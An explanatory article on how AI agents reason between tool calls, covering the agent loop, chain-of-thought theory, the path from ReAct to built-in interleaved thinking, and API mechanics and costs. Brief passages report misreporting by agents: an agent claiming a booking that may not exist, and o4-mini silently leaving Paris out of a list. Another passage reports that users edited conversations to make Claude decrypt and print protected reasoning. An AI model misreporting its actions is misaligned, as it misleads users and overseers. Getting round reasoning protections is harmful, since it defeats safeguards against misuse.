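# Interleaved thinking: how AI agents reason between tool calls, and what that means for caution and cost

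## Tool-using agents and the points at which they can reason

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. With interleaved thinking, the model can write out reasoning after each tool result, before it chooses its next action. Earlier reasoning models reasoned only once, before their first action. When and how much the model reasons matters because some actions are hard to undo, and because reasoning costs money and takes up space in the model's context window.

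### The loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of a small programming job in the guide to its agent software. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. The model first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then requests auth.ts and the test file, and receives their contents. Next it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and this time all three pass. It has nothing left to request, so it writes a final message telling the user that the bug is fixed.

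Each request in this job is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The list of failures and the contents of the files are tool results. A step is a round of calls and results, plus any reasoning before the calls, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps. This trajectory has three steps and a final reply. The third step contains two calls, the edit and the test run, and the model wrote both before seeing either result.

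Here, "assistant turn" means everything between the user's message and the finished reply. Anthropic's guide uses "turn" more narrowly, for each pass through the loop, so it counts four in the job above. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" in the wider sense, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes text, and it "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the requests, picks the tool calls out of the replies, runs them and adds the output to the conversation. (For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers.) The model can therefore report an action that didn't happen. In a guide to testing agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with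 "Your flight has been booked", when whether a reservation exists depends on the booking database. A developer can also set rules that block a tool call before it runs, in which case the model receives a rejection message instead of a result.

A model retains nothing between requests, so each time the harness sends the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's message, and every call and result so far. In the auth.ts job, the first request contains little more than the task, while the fourth also contains the three failures, both files, the edit and the output of the second test run. Some providers can store the history so that the harness doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process all of it. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

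### What reasoning tokens add

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller. Developers train a reasoning model to write out its reasoning before it answers or acts, and the tokens it uses for this are called reasoning tokens, or thinking. OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a Claude model uses them to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. Users rarely see the raw text. OpenAI hides it, and Anthropic returns at most a summary.

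Writing things down helps a language model because of how it produces text. Most current language models are transformers, which generate each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A pass can perform many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can run in sequence, each depending on the one before. Written tokens lift that limit because the model reads its own output back in, so each pass can start from what the last one produced.

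Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing intermediate steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. Their result applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a transformer answers directly, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which logic circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. If it first writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. However, it remains limited to AC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

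The same researchers trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition splits easily into parallel parts, and one layer was enough for its simplest case. The other three tasks probably require sequential steps. Composing permutations, for example, is like following a ball under a series of shuffled cups, where each shuffle acts on the order the last one left. On these three tasks, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps succeeded with few layers. These results concern what a transformer can compute, not how well a particular commercial model uses its tokens.

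Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on a real family of models, Google's Gemma 3. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. For the largest Gemma 3 model they calculated an upper bound of

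11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. By this formula, doubling the length of the conversation lengthens the chain by just 20 operations, whereas each further token that the model writes starts a new chain of up to the full length.

A long error log gives an agent more to read but hardly any more room to reason about it step by step. That room comes from the tokens the agent writes after the log and before its next tool call. Planning is one task that needs it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the problem of choosing a good series of actions.

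But extra computation can help a model even when the text it writes contains no reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) replaced the written reasoning steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and found that transformers still did better on certain problems than they did without the filler. This held only for problems that break into parallel parts, and only with suitable training data, so it does not undercut the results on long sequential chains. It still means that the reasoning a model writes before a risky command may not describe the computation that led to the command.

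### Three arrangements

A compact notation helps in comparing the places where reasoning can go. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, uses r for a stretch of reasoning, a for an action and o for an observation, which is to say the tool's output. A number gives the step. An interleaved trajectory of T steps is then

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

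An action may consist of several tool calls that the model issues together, as in the third step of the auth.ts job. For a task of three steps, the possibilities look like this:

```
No thinking:    task →      a1 → o1 →      a2 → o2 →      a3 → o3 →      reply
Up-front:       task → r1 → a1 → o1 →      a2 → o2 →      a3 → o3 →      reply
Interleaved:    task → r1 → a1 → o1 → r2 → a2 → o2 → r3 → a3 → o3 → r4 → reply
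```

Without thinking, the model begins each tool call directly after the preceding text. With up-front thinking, it reasons once, in r₁, and can use the user's message and any earlier conversation. In the auth.ts job, the model might decide in r₁ to run the tests first, but it could not consider the three failures because no test had run yet. With interleaved thinking, it also reasons after seeing the failures (r₂) and after reading the two files, just before the edit (r₃).

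A model that reasons only at the start can still adapt to tool results, because it has o₁ and o₂ in front of it when it writes a₃. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* therefore overstates the problem when it faults up-front reasoning for "preventing adaptation to intermediate observations". The model can't, however, work through those results in writing before it acts. Often this doesn't matter. If an error message names a file, the model can open that file without deliberating. But suppose the tests in auth.ts fail because someone changed the login rules on purpose, so the tests are out of date and the code is right. Before it edits anything, the model has to consider the failures alongside both files and the user's request, and a single pass leaves little room for this kind of sequential work.

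An example in Anthropic's documentation on thinking follows the same pattern. A user reports that a login test fails once the system has been up for an hour. After receiving a tool result, the model writes a block of reasoning. It then briefly confirms to the user that the retry code never refreshes an expired token (a login credential), and calls a tool to edit the file. Before seeing any tool results, the model might have guessed this cause but could not have confirmed it.

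Interleaved thinking allows the model to reason between tool calls but doesn't require it to. Current Claude models determine whether a request needs thinking and how much, so r₂ or r₃ can be empty. Interleaved thinking also doesn't guarantee that r₁ is still in the conversation when the model writes r₃, because some systems discard earlier reasoning.

Planning everything first can also be a reasonable choice. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) find the same division among older methods that relied on prompting alone. Some alternated reasoning with action, and others separated planning from execution. ReWOO separated them to reduce the overhead of going back and forth between the model and its tools.

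### The context window and prompt caching

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting its input, reasoning and output. Each step adds to the conversation, so a long trajectory can fill the window, and a large file or a command with long output can use thousands of tokens in a single step. Harnesses commonly respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. For example, the summary could omit an instruction to leave a particular system alone.

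Resending the conversation also means that the model processes the same text repeatedly. If an agent's first request contains 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the fiftieth request contains 108,000 tokens, but the fifty requests together contain 2.95 million. Over a hundred requests the total reaches 10.9 million, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Prompt caching removes most of this repetition. The provider stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt, its prefix, and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. The model would then process only about 108,000 tokens afresh over fifty requests and 208,000 over a hundred, and the provider would charge a lower price for the rest. Bolin explains that OpenAI's coding agent adds new material at the end of the prompt so that the old prompt stays intact as the prefix of the new one.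 A change near the beginning would force the model to process everything after it again.

### Caution and cost

Some mistakes in a trajectory are easy to undo. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the file if the edit was wrong. It saves no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. Examples are deleting data that has no backup and sending a payment. If a₃ is irreversible, the model can recognise the error in r₄ but can no longer prevent it. The first question about interleaved thinking is therefore where in a trajectory a model can exercise caution, and which actions it can still reconsider at those points.

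The provider bills the extra reasoning as output when the model writes it. If the reasoning stays in the conversation, it also takes up space in the context window and lengthens every later request. Removing it, however, can change the prefix that caching depends on.

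## From thinking once to thinking after every tool result

In 2022, before companies sold reasoning models, researchers got an ordinary language model to reason between tool calls by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. When Anthropic gave a Claude model built-in thinking in early 2025, the model thought only before its first tool call, and developers had to improvise a way to make it reason between calls. Within three months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that could reason after a tool result. By late 2026, developers could no longer turn off reasoning in several of the two companies' leading models.

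### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, treated a thought as one more kind of action. An agent normally chooses each action from a set A, which might contain searching, clicking and opening a drawer. They enlarged this set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of all language. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation. Its only effect is on the context that the model reads before its next action: if the context is c_t and the model writes the thought â_t, the next context is c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

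The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without any further training. The prompts included between one and six examples in which a person had written thoughts alongside the actions. For question answering, a thought came before every action. For tasks with many actions, the examples contained only a few thoughts, and the model chose where to put its own.

The thoughts helped most on long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a task such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. Across 134 games, the model succeeded 71% of the time with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, and 48% with the worst. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of what it had already done or fail to break the goal into parts. On WebShop,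 a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

The content of the thoughts also mattered. In one variant, the model could only restate what it had observed and what remained to be done. The best ALFWorld score was 53% with this restriction, down from 71%, because the model often misjudged whether it had finished part of the task or didn't work out where an object was likely to be.

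Results on question answering were more mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly when it alternated thoughts with Wikipedia searches and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory alone. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9% with searching and 56.3% without. Yao and colleagues then labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned from memory and none when it could search. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of failures with searching and 16% without. The fixed alternation of thoughts and searches made the model's reasoning less flexible, and in one common error it kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

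*ReAct* soon became a standard way to build agents, but it also drew criticism. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method on ALFWorld and attributed its success to how closely the examples resembled the task at hand, rather than to the alternation or the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could upset the results. Similarity can't fully explain the original 26-point gap, because Yao and colleagues used the same example games for the prompts with and without thoughts, so both sets resembled the test games equally. But the finding does make that gap a poor guide to how much thinking between actions would help a model that isn't imitating examples.

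Yao and colleagues showed that thoughts help an agent finish a task, but their tests did not measure whether thoughts make it careful. They deliberately left out dangerous actions, and the agent on WebShop could not actually buy anything.

In a further experiment with smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, alternating thoughts with actions was the worst of four methods when the models were only prompted, but the best after they were trained on 3,000 successful trajectories. So a model may need training before it benefits much from alternating thoughts with actions.

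### Built-in thinking that stopped at the first tool call

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a feature called extended thinking, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before responding. Anthropic told developers that the model would think before making tool requests, but would not think again after receiving the results until the user's next message. Alex Albert of Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company's earlier models did all their reasoning first and then called their tools.

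This was a step back from ReAct in one respect, though the model now reasoned at far greater length and without needing examples. The reason was probably a combination of the feature's purpose and how Anthropic defined a response. Anthropic recommended extended thinking for mathematics, physics, and financial or legal analysis, where the user supplies everything at the start and the model reasons at length to reach an answer. It suggested leaving thinking off for routine agentic tasks and for operating a computer. Anthropic also describes a tool call as a pause in a response that the model has already begun and continues when the result arrives. If thinking comes before the response, and the response spans all the tool calls, the model can't think again until the user sends another message.

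The model could write ordinary text between calls, as ReAct agents had done, but its built-in reasoning ended before the first tool result arrived.

### The "think" tool

On March 20, 2025, less than a month after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic published a way around this limit in *The "think" tool*. A developer adds a "think" tool to the agent's list alongside the real ones. It takes a single text input, called "thought", and does nothing, as Willison (2025) observed the next day in *The "think" tool*. In the tool's description, the model reads that it should use the tool for complex reasoning and that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database".

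It works because the model has to write the thought to make the call. The harness records the call like any other, and the text stays in the conversation, where the model can build on it when choosing its next action. This is a new form of ReAct's enlarged action set, which includes an action that only adds words to the context. Since a model can call a tool after any result, it could now reason in the middle of a turn, even though its built-in thinking could not resume there.

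#### The customer service tests

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench (tau-bench), where an agent plays a customer service representative handling requests from a simulated customer, such as a change to a booking. The agent has to follow the company's written policy while reading and altering the company's database. The score, written pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. This is the ordinary success rate when k = 1, but at k = 5 it measures reliability, since the agent has to succeed all five times.

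In the airline part of the benchmark, Anthropic compared four set-ups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the easier retail part it compared three. Its tables of results contain these figures:

| Set-up | Success in one attempt | Success in all of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no thinking | 0.332 | 0.100 |
| Airline, extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 |
| Airline, "think" tool | 0.404 | 0.100 |
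| Airline, "think" tool with optimized prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 |
| Retail, no thinking | 0.783 | 0.583 |
| Retail, extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.548 |
| Retail, "think" tool | 0.812 | 0.626 |

Anthropic gives the airline result in the text of the same post as a rise from 0.370 to 0.570, an improvement of 54%. The figures in its table, 0.332 and 0.584, give an improvement of 76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch, but the gain is large with either pair of numbers. The retail figures, 0.783 and 0.812, are the same throughout the post.

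In the table, most of the airline gain came from the optimized prompt, which raised the success rate by 0.180 after the tool alone had raised it by 0.072. The prompt told the model to use the tool before taking any action or replying to the customer after receiving tool results. The model was supposed to use this step to list the rules that applied to the request, check that it had all the information it needed, verify that the planned action complied with policy, and check the tool results for errors. The prompt also included worked examples. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the model notes that it must find out the ticket class, whether the booking is less than 24 hours old, whether the customer has insurance, and whether any part of the trip has already taken place. It plans to get confirmation before canceling anything.

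With the tool alone, the model succeeded in all five attempts on 10% of the airline tasks, the same share as with no thinking. With the prompt added, it did so on 34%. Anthropic concluded that the tool made the model more consistent. That is true of the retail agent and the prompted airline agent, but the tool did not make the airline agent reliable without guidance on what to check.

The comparison with extended thinking is harder to interpret. In the airline tests, the tool with its prompt clearly beat extended thinking, but Anthropic did not report a test of extended thinking with an equivalent prompt. When neither had a prompt, they scored about the same (0.412 for extended thinking and 0.404 for the tool). The two set-ups may also have differed less than they seem to, because extended thinking could run again after every new message from the customer. In the retail tests, where neither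 had special instructions, the tool scored 0.812 and extended thinking scored 0.770, slightly worse than no thinking. This is some evidence that reasoning after tool results helped where reasoning before them did not, but it comes from one model on one set of tasks.

#### The coding test and the limits

Anthropic also tried the tool on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. It gave the tool a different description, which suggested that after finding the source of a bug or seeing tests fail, the model should think of several possible fixes and judge which would be simplest and most effective. Across 30 samples with the tool and 144 without it, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average. This gain was small in practice, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001) and was large compared with the variation between samples (d = 1.47).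 The tool contributed to an overall score of 0.623, which Anthropic described as the state of the art at the time.

The tool did not improve performance on tasks that needed a single tool call or several calls made at once, where no result arrives in time to influence a later call. It also did not help with simple instructions that had few constraints, which the model already followed well enough. The tool lengthens the prompt, and each call to it uses output tokens. Anthropic recommended it for long chains of calls, settings with detailed policies, and decisions in which each step builds on the last and mistakes have serious consequences.

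Anthropic changed the recommendation before the year ended. In a note dated December 15, 2025, it advised developers to use extended thinking instead of a dedicated tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and was better integrated. By then, newer Claude models could think between tool calls without such a tool.

### Models that call tools while they reason

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025. It had taught both models when and how to use tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that lead to good results. In ChatGPT, the models could search the web, read the results and search again if they needed more. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how summer energy use in California will compare with the year before, and the model can find utility data, write code to build a forecast, draw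 a graph and explain the factors behind the prediction. In the accompanying system card, a safety report, OpenAI added that the models could crop or transform an image while reasoning.

OpenAI said in its announcement that its reasoning models could, for the first time, use and combine every tool within ChatGPT. It did not claim to have made the first model that reasons between tool calls.

Developers got these abilities in stages. At launch, they could connect o3 and o4-mini to their own tools, and OpenAI's Responses API, which software uses to send requests to the models, could preserve the reasoning around each call. OpenAI planned to add its own tools, such as web search and running code, later. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), published on May 21, announced that both models could now call tools directly within their reasoning in the API.

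A worked example in OpenAI's *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025), dated April 25, shows what this looked like to API users. The user asks for the internal ID numbers of recent Olympic host cities and for any Olympic news from them in 2025. The small model o4-mini makes 18 calls one after another, nine to look up IDs and nine to search for news, and the API returns a reasoning item before each call and another before the final answer. Nearly all of these items have an empty summary. The exception comes after the search for news about Vancouver, where the summary records that the Invictus Games, a sports event for wounded soldiers and veterans, are not related to the Olympics and should be left out. The model could hardly have planned to leave them out before it saw any search results.

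Anthropic followed on May 22 with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which could alternate between reasoning and tool use, a feature then in beta (*Introducing Claude 4*, 2025). Developers who used the API had to turn the feature on by adding a line called a "beta header" to each request. Without it, the models still thought only once, at the start. In an example from Anthropic, a calculator returns a company's total sales, and with the header Claude can think about that figure before it queries a database of past revenue.

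### Open-weight models and Gemini

Over the following months the practice spread to companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025. The model returns its thinking as readable text, which MiniMax asked developers to leave in the conversation history. The company later measured the effect of removing it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November and reported that the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. DeepSeek described V3.2, released in December, as its first model to integrate thinking into tool use. Z.ai traces interleaved thinking in its GLM models back to GLM-4.5, from July 2025. In December, it released GLM-4.7, which let developers switch thinking on or off from one turn to the next.

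Google's Gemini models pass reasoning along differently, by attaching a "thought signature", an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, to their output. The developer's software can't read the signature but sends it back with the tool result so that the model can continue its reasoning. Google made returning signatures compulsory for tool calls with Gemini 3, released in November 2025, and a request that lacks a required signature fails.

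These descriptions come from the companies and cover different things: how long a model can keep working, whether a developer can turn thinking off, and how reasoning carries over from one request to the next. They don't show which model makes the best use of thinking between tool calls.

### Late 2026

Anthropic moved from offering interleaved thinking on request to building it in. On Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, developers still had to add the beta header, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not support the feature. With the 4.6 generation, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model determines when and how much to think. Interleaving is automatic on every model that supports adaptive thinking. At first, developers had to turn adaptive thinking on. From the Claude 5 models onward it is on by default, and a growing number of models don't let developers turn it off. According to Anthropic,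 Claude Opus 5.5 and all the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models reject requests to disable thinking.

Some cheaper models are less restrictive. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the request except at the two highest effort levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects it but has a "between_tools" setting that turns off the thinking at the start. Under that setting, the model still writes progress updates between tool calls, which are short notes telling the person watching the agent what it has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic doesn't count these updates as interleaved thinking.

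OpenAI's models have changed in a similar way. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can think between tool calls. Developers can still set GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to "none", but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept that value.

Even a model whose thinking can't be turned off may skip it when a request looks simple. Anthropic first published the guide *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has since rewritten it for Sonnet 5.5. In the current version's example, if the user just asks about the weather in Paris, the model usually calls the weather tool without thinking. To make it reason reliably, the guide sets effort to the second-highest level and asks the model whether to move an outdoor dinner in Paris indoors that evening. In its summarized thinking before the call, the model notes only that it needs to check the weather.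 After the tool returns 65°F and rain, the model thinks again and notes that it has no forecast and doesn't know when the rain will stop. It recommends moving the dinner indoors and tells the user what it could not check.

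## How the loop runs, request by request

A user asks a company's AI agent how much revenue it would make by selling 150 units at $50 each, and how that compares with an average month. The agent has a calculator and a tool that queries the company's database. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* uses this question to show what interleaved thinking changes. In both versions, the harness makes three requests:

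| Request | What the harness sends | Response without interleaved thinking | Response with interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool descriptions and the question | Thinking that plans the multiplication and the database query, then a calculator call | Thinking that plans the multiplication, then a calculator call |
| 2 | Everything so far and the result, 7500 | A database call | Thinking about the result and what to compare it with, then a database call |
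| 3 | Everything so far and the result, 5200 | The answer | Thinking that works out the difference, then the answer |

The model can make one call after another with or without interleaved thinking, and here both the calls and the answer are the same: $7,500 is 44% above the monthly average of $5,200. Interleaving changes where thinking can appear. Without it, the model has to plan before it has any figures and later write "44%" straight into the answer, instead of working out the percentage first.

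The difference hardly matters for a sum this simple. But if the query had returned 5.2 because the database records revenue in thousands of dollars, a model that could think after seeing the result would be more likely to notice the problem before telling the user that revenue was more than a thousand times the average.

### What goes back and forth

The model's first response is a list of blocks, including a thinking block and a calculator call with an ID and the input "150 * 50". The response also has a stop reason field set to "tool_use", which signals that the harness has a tool to run.

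The harness runs the calculator and adds two messages to the conversation. One contains the model's blocks, unchanged, and the other contains the result and the ID of the call that produced it. The harness then sends the whole conversation back. It does the same after the database query. The third response contains no tool call and its stop reason is "end_turn", so the loop ends. If the model makes several calls in one response, the harness runs them all and returns the results in a single message.

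In Anthropic's API, the message that contains a tool result has the role "user", just like the original question. This can mislead developers, because the user hasn't said anything new and the model is still in the middle of the same assistant turn. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a tool result is instead a separate type of item called "function_call_output", so it doesn't look like a user message.

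On Claude models, one thinking setting has to cover the whole turn. A developer can't leave thinking off for the calculator call and switch it on when the database result arrives. If they try, the API runs that request without thinking and returns no error. To let the model think before a risky step late in a turn, the developer has to turn thinking on before the turn begins.

The harness has to send the thinking blocks back with each tool result because the model can build only on the reasoning it gets back. In the version without interleaved thinking, the plan to query the database exists only in the first thinking block, but the user's question makes that step obvious even if the block is lost. Losing the block would matter more if the agent had reasoned at length about which of two databases to change.

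According to Albert, if the harness edits a thinking block, Claude Sonnet 5.5's API rejects the request. If the harness leaves the blocks out, the API accepts the request, but the model continues the task without the reasoning behind its tool call. The second mistake is easier to overlook because the API returns no error. The API is stricter with older Claude models when a developer uses a fixed thinking budget, because it requires the latest assistant turn to start with a thinking block.

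### Reasoning that developers carry but cannot read

Each Claude thinking block has a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the block goes back to the API, Anthropic's server decrypts this copy and puts it into the model's prompt, so the model reads the original reasoning rather than the text the developer saw. The server also uses the signature to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning. Many blocks arrive with the readable field empty, and the API ignores any text a developer adds to it.

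Developers therefore store and resend reasoning that they can't read or change. For example, a developer who wants the agent to remember that a database has no backup can't add that to the agent's reasoning, and has to put it in the instructions or another message.

Anthropic sometimes redacts part of the reasoning for safety. The API then returns a block labelled "redacted_thinking", which contains only encrypted data. The harness has to send these blocks back too. Anthropic warns that the API rejects the request if the harness keeps only the blocks labelled "thinking".

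Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to hinder unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A model trained this way could gain some of Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse. Encryption alone was not enough, because a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, as Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains. On its newest models, Anthropic therefore also checks whether anything before the block has changed.

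Encrypted reasoning can also conceal private information. If the model repeats a customer's details while thinking, someone inspecting the transcript won't see them there. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a thinking block works only in the account that created it or a linked account, which helps protect the reasoning if a transcript leaks. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared, presumably because any of those blocks could repeat it.

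OpenAI lets developers choose who stores the reasoning. By default, OpenAI saves each response for 30 days, according to its *Conversation state*. The harness can then send only the new tool result and the previous response's ID, and OpenAI supplies the rest of the conversation, including the reasoning items. This simplifies the harness but doesn't reduce input costs, because OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens.

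When a developer turns storage off, or an organization has an arrangement under which OpenAI retains none of its data, OpenAI includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning in each reasoning item. The harness has to keep every item and return them all in their original order, much as it would with Claude's thinking blocks. A company that can't leave its data on OpenAI's servers can still use a model that reasons across tool calls.

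### When the model thinks, and how much

On older Claude models, the developer sets a thinking budget in tokens. The minimum is 1,024, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* suggests starting with at least 16,000 for complex tasks. The budget is a target, and the model may stop well before reaching it. A separate setting, max_tokens, is a hard limit on everything the model writes in one response, including its thinking.

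The budget normally has to be smaller than max_tokens, since the thinking and the answer have to fit into the same response. With interleaved thinking, the budget can be larger because it covers all the thinking blocks in an assistant turn, while max_tokens still applies to each response separately. For example, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, a developer could set a budget of 30,000. The model could then use 10,000 tokens of thinking in each of its three responses to the revenue question. It could also use most of the budget before its first tool call, because none of it is reserved for later steps.

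Newer Claude models use adaptive thinking instead, and from the 4.7 generation onward they reject a fixed budget. Claude Opus 4.6 accepts both, but it can think between tool calls only in adaptive mode. A model with a budget always thinks at the start of its response, while one using adaptive thinking decides at each request whether to think. In the revenue example, it could think before the calculator call, skip thinking before the database call and think again before the answer.

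Developers influence whether and how much the model thinks mainly through the effort setting, which has up to five levels, depending on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes these levels. At "low", the model skips thinking for simple tasks. At "medium", the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it thinks moderately and may skip thinking for simple queries. At "high", the default on most other models, it thinks on most requests that would benefit. At "xhigh" and "max", it thinks more readily and in more depth. The API writes the effort level into the prompt, where the model reads it. No level guarantees that the model will think on a particular request.

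According to Anthropic, most of the reasoning in a tool-using task typically comes in the first request after the user's message. When a later request only adds a tool result, the model can skip thinking even at the "xhigh" and "max" effort settings. It also tends to think less per request as the conversation gets longer. Thinking less can be sensible if a result needs no interpretation. But an agent often gathers information first and makes changes afterward, so a consequential action can come when the model tends to think less. A high effort setting makes thinking more likely at that stage but doesn't ensure it.

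A developer can also add "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. Anthropic suggests that a harness could add such phrases automatically, encouraging thinking when the agent is planning and discouraging it for routine confirmations. The effect depends on the exact wording, and the discouraging phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic advises developers to test any such instruction on a sample of their own requests by comparing how often thinking blocks appear with and without it.

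With OpenAI's models, too, the developer chooses an effort level, and within that level the model uses fewer reasoning tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. On supported models from GPT-6 onward, the developer can also change the effort level partway through a conversation, for instance to raise it before difficult work.

### What developers can see

Developers can read at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model. The model that did the thinking never receives this summary, because it gets its original reasoning back through the signature. The API returns summaries by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Most newer models default to "omitted", which returns thinking blocks containing only the signature. Omitting the summary lets the visible answer start sooner but doesn't reduce the price, because Anthropic charges for the full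 reasoning either way.

An empty thinking block still shows that the model wrote something at that point. The API also reports how many tokens went into thinking. In one of Anthropic's examples, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens were thinking. A developer can therefore check whether an agent thought before it deleted a file, and roughly how much, but can't read what it thought. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several recent Claude models can refuse such a request. The API then gives "reasoning_extraction" as the category of the refusal.

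OpenAI provides summaries only on request. Even then, many can be empty, as they were in OpenAI's example of o4-mini looking up Olympic host cities. In another run from the same April 2025 guide, the user asked whether any city that had hosted the Summer Olympics in the last 20 years had both an internal ID beginning with a number and a temperate climate. The user told the model to look up the IDs and search the web for the climates.

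The summary of the model's first stretch of reasoning shows that it left out Paris because it believed the city had not yet hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, which had already taken place. The final answer doesn't mention this decision and presents Beijing, London, Rio de Janeiro and Tokyo as the full list of hosts, so someone who reads only the answer could easily miss the error.

The ID lookups showed that only Beijing and Rio had IDs beginning with a number, so only their climates mattered. But the model searched the web for the climates of London and Tokyo, and described those of Beijing and Rio without looking them up. It had reasoned after seeing the IDs, but the summary of that reasoning was empty. A developer can therefore see that the model thought between the two sets of tool calls, but can't see why it made such an odd choice.

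### Progress updates and the "between_tools" setting

Several recent Claude models write progress updates, such as the note about the expired login token in Anthropic's example. These updates are easy to mistake for interleaved thinking because the API returns both in thinking blocks. Each update has its own block and signature and comes directly before the tool call it introduces. The model writes at most one update per call and can skip it.

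What the developer sees depends on the display setting:

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress update |
|---|---|---|
| "omitted" (the default on these models) | Empty block | Empty block |
| "updates" | Empty block | Block with readable text |
| "summarized" | Block with readable text | Block with readable text, which looks the same as reasoning |

With "summarized", a readable block before a tool call doesn't prove that the model reasoned about the last result, because the model may only have been telling the user what it was about to do. With "updates", any readable block is a progress update, so a product can show it as a status line while the reasoning stays hidden. The readable text is a summary of the model's note, usually a sentence or two long. When the block goes back to the API, the model receives the full note.

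Anthropic separates updates from interleaved thinking because they have different purposes and either can occur without the other. The model can also do both before the same call. An update could still influence the tool call that follows it, since the model reads its own text as it writes. But a sentence announcing the next action gives the model little opportunity to question whether that action is a good idea.

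Updates are also an unreliable way to follow an agent's work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that this model writes fewer of them at higher effort and in longer chains of tool calls, so users may see nothing for minutes at a time. Anthropic advises developers to check first whether their software displays the updates, because the default setting returns them empty.

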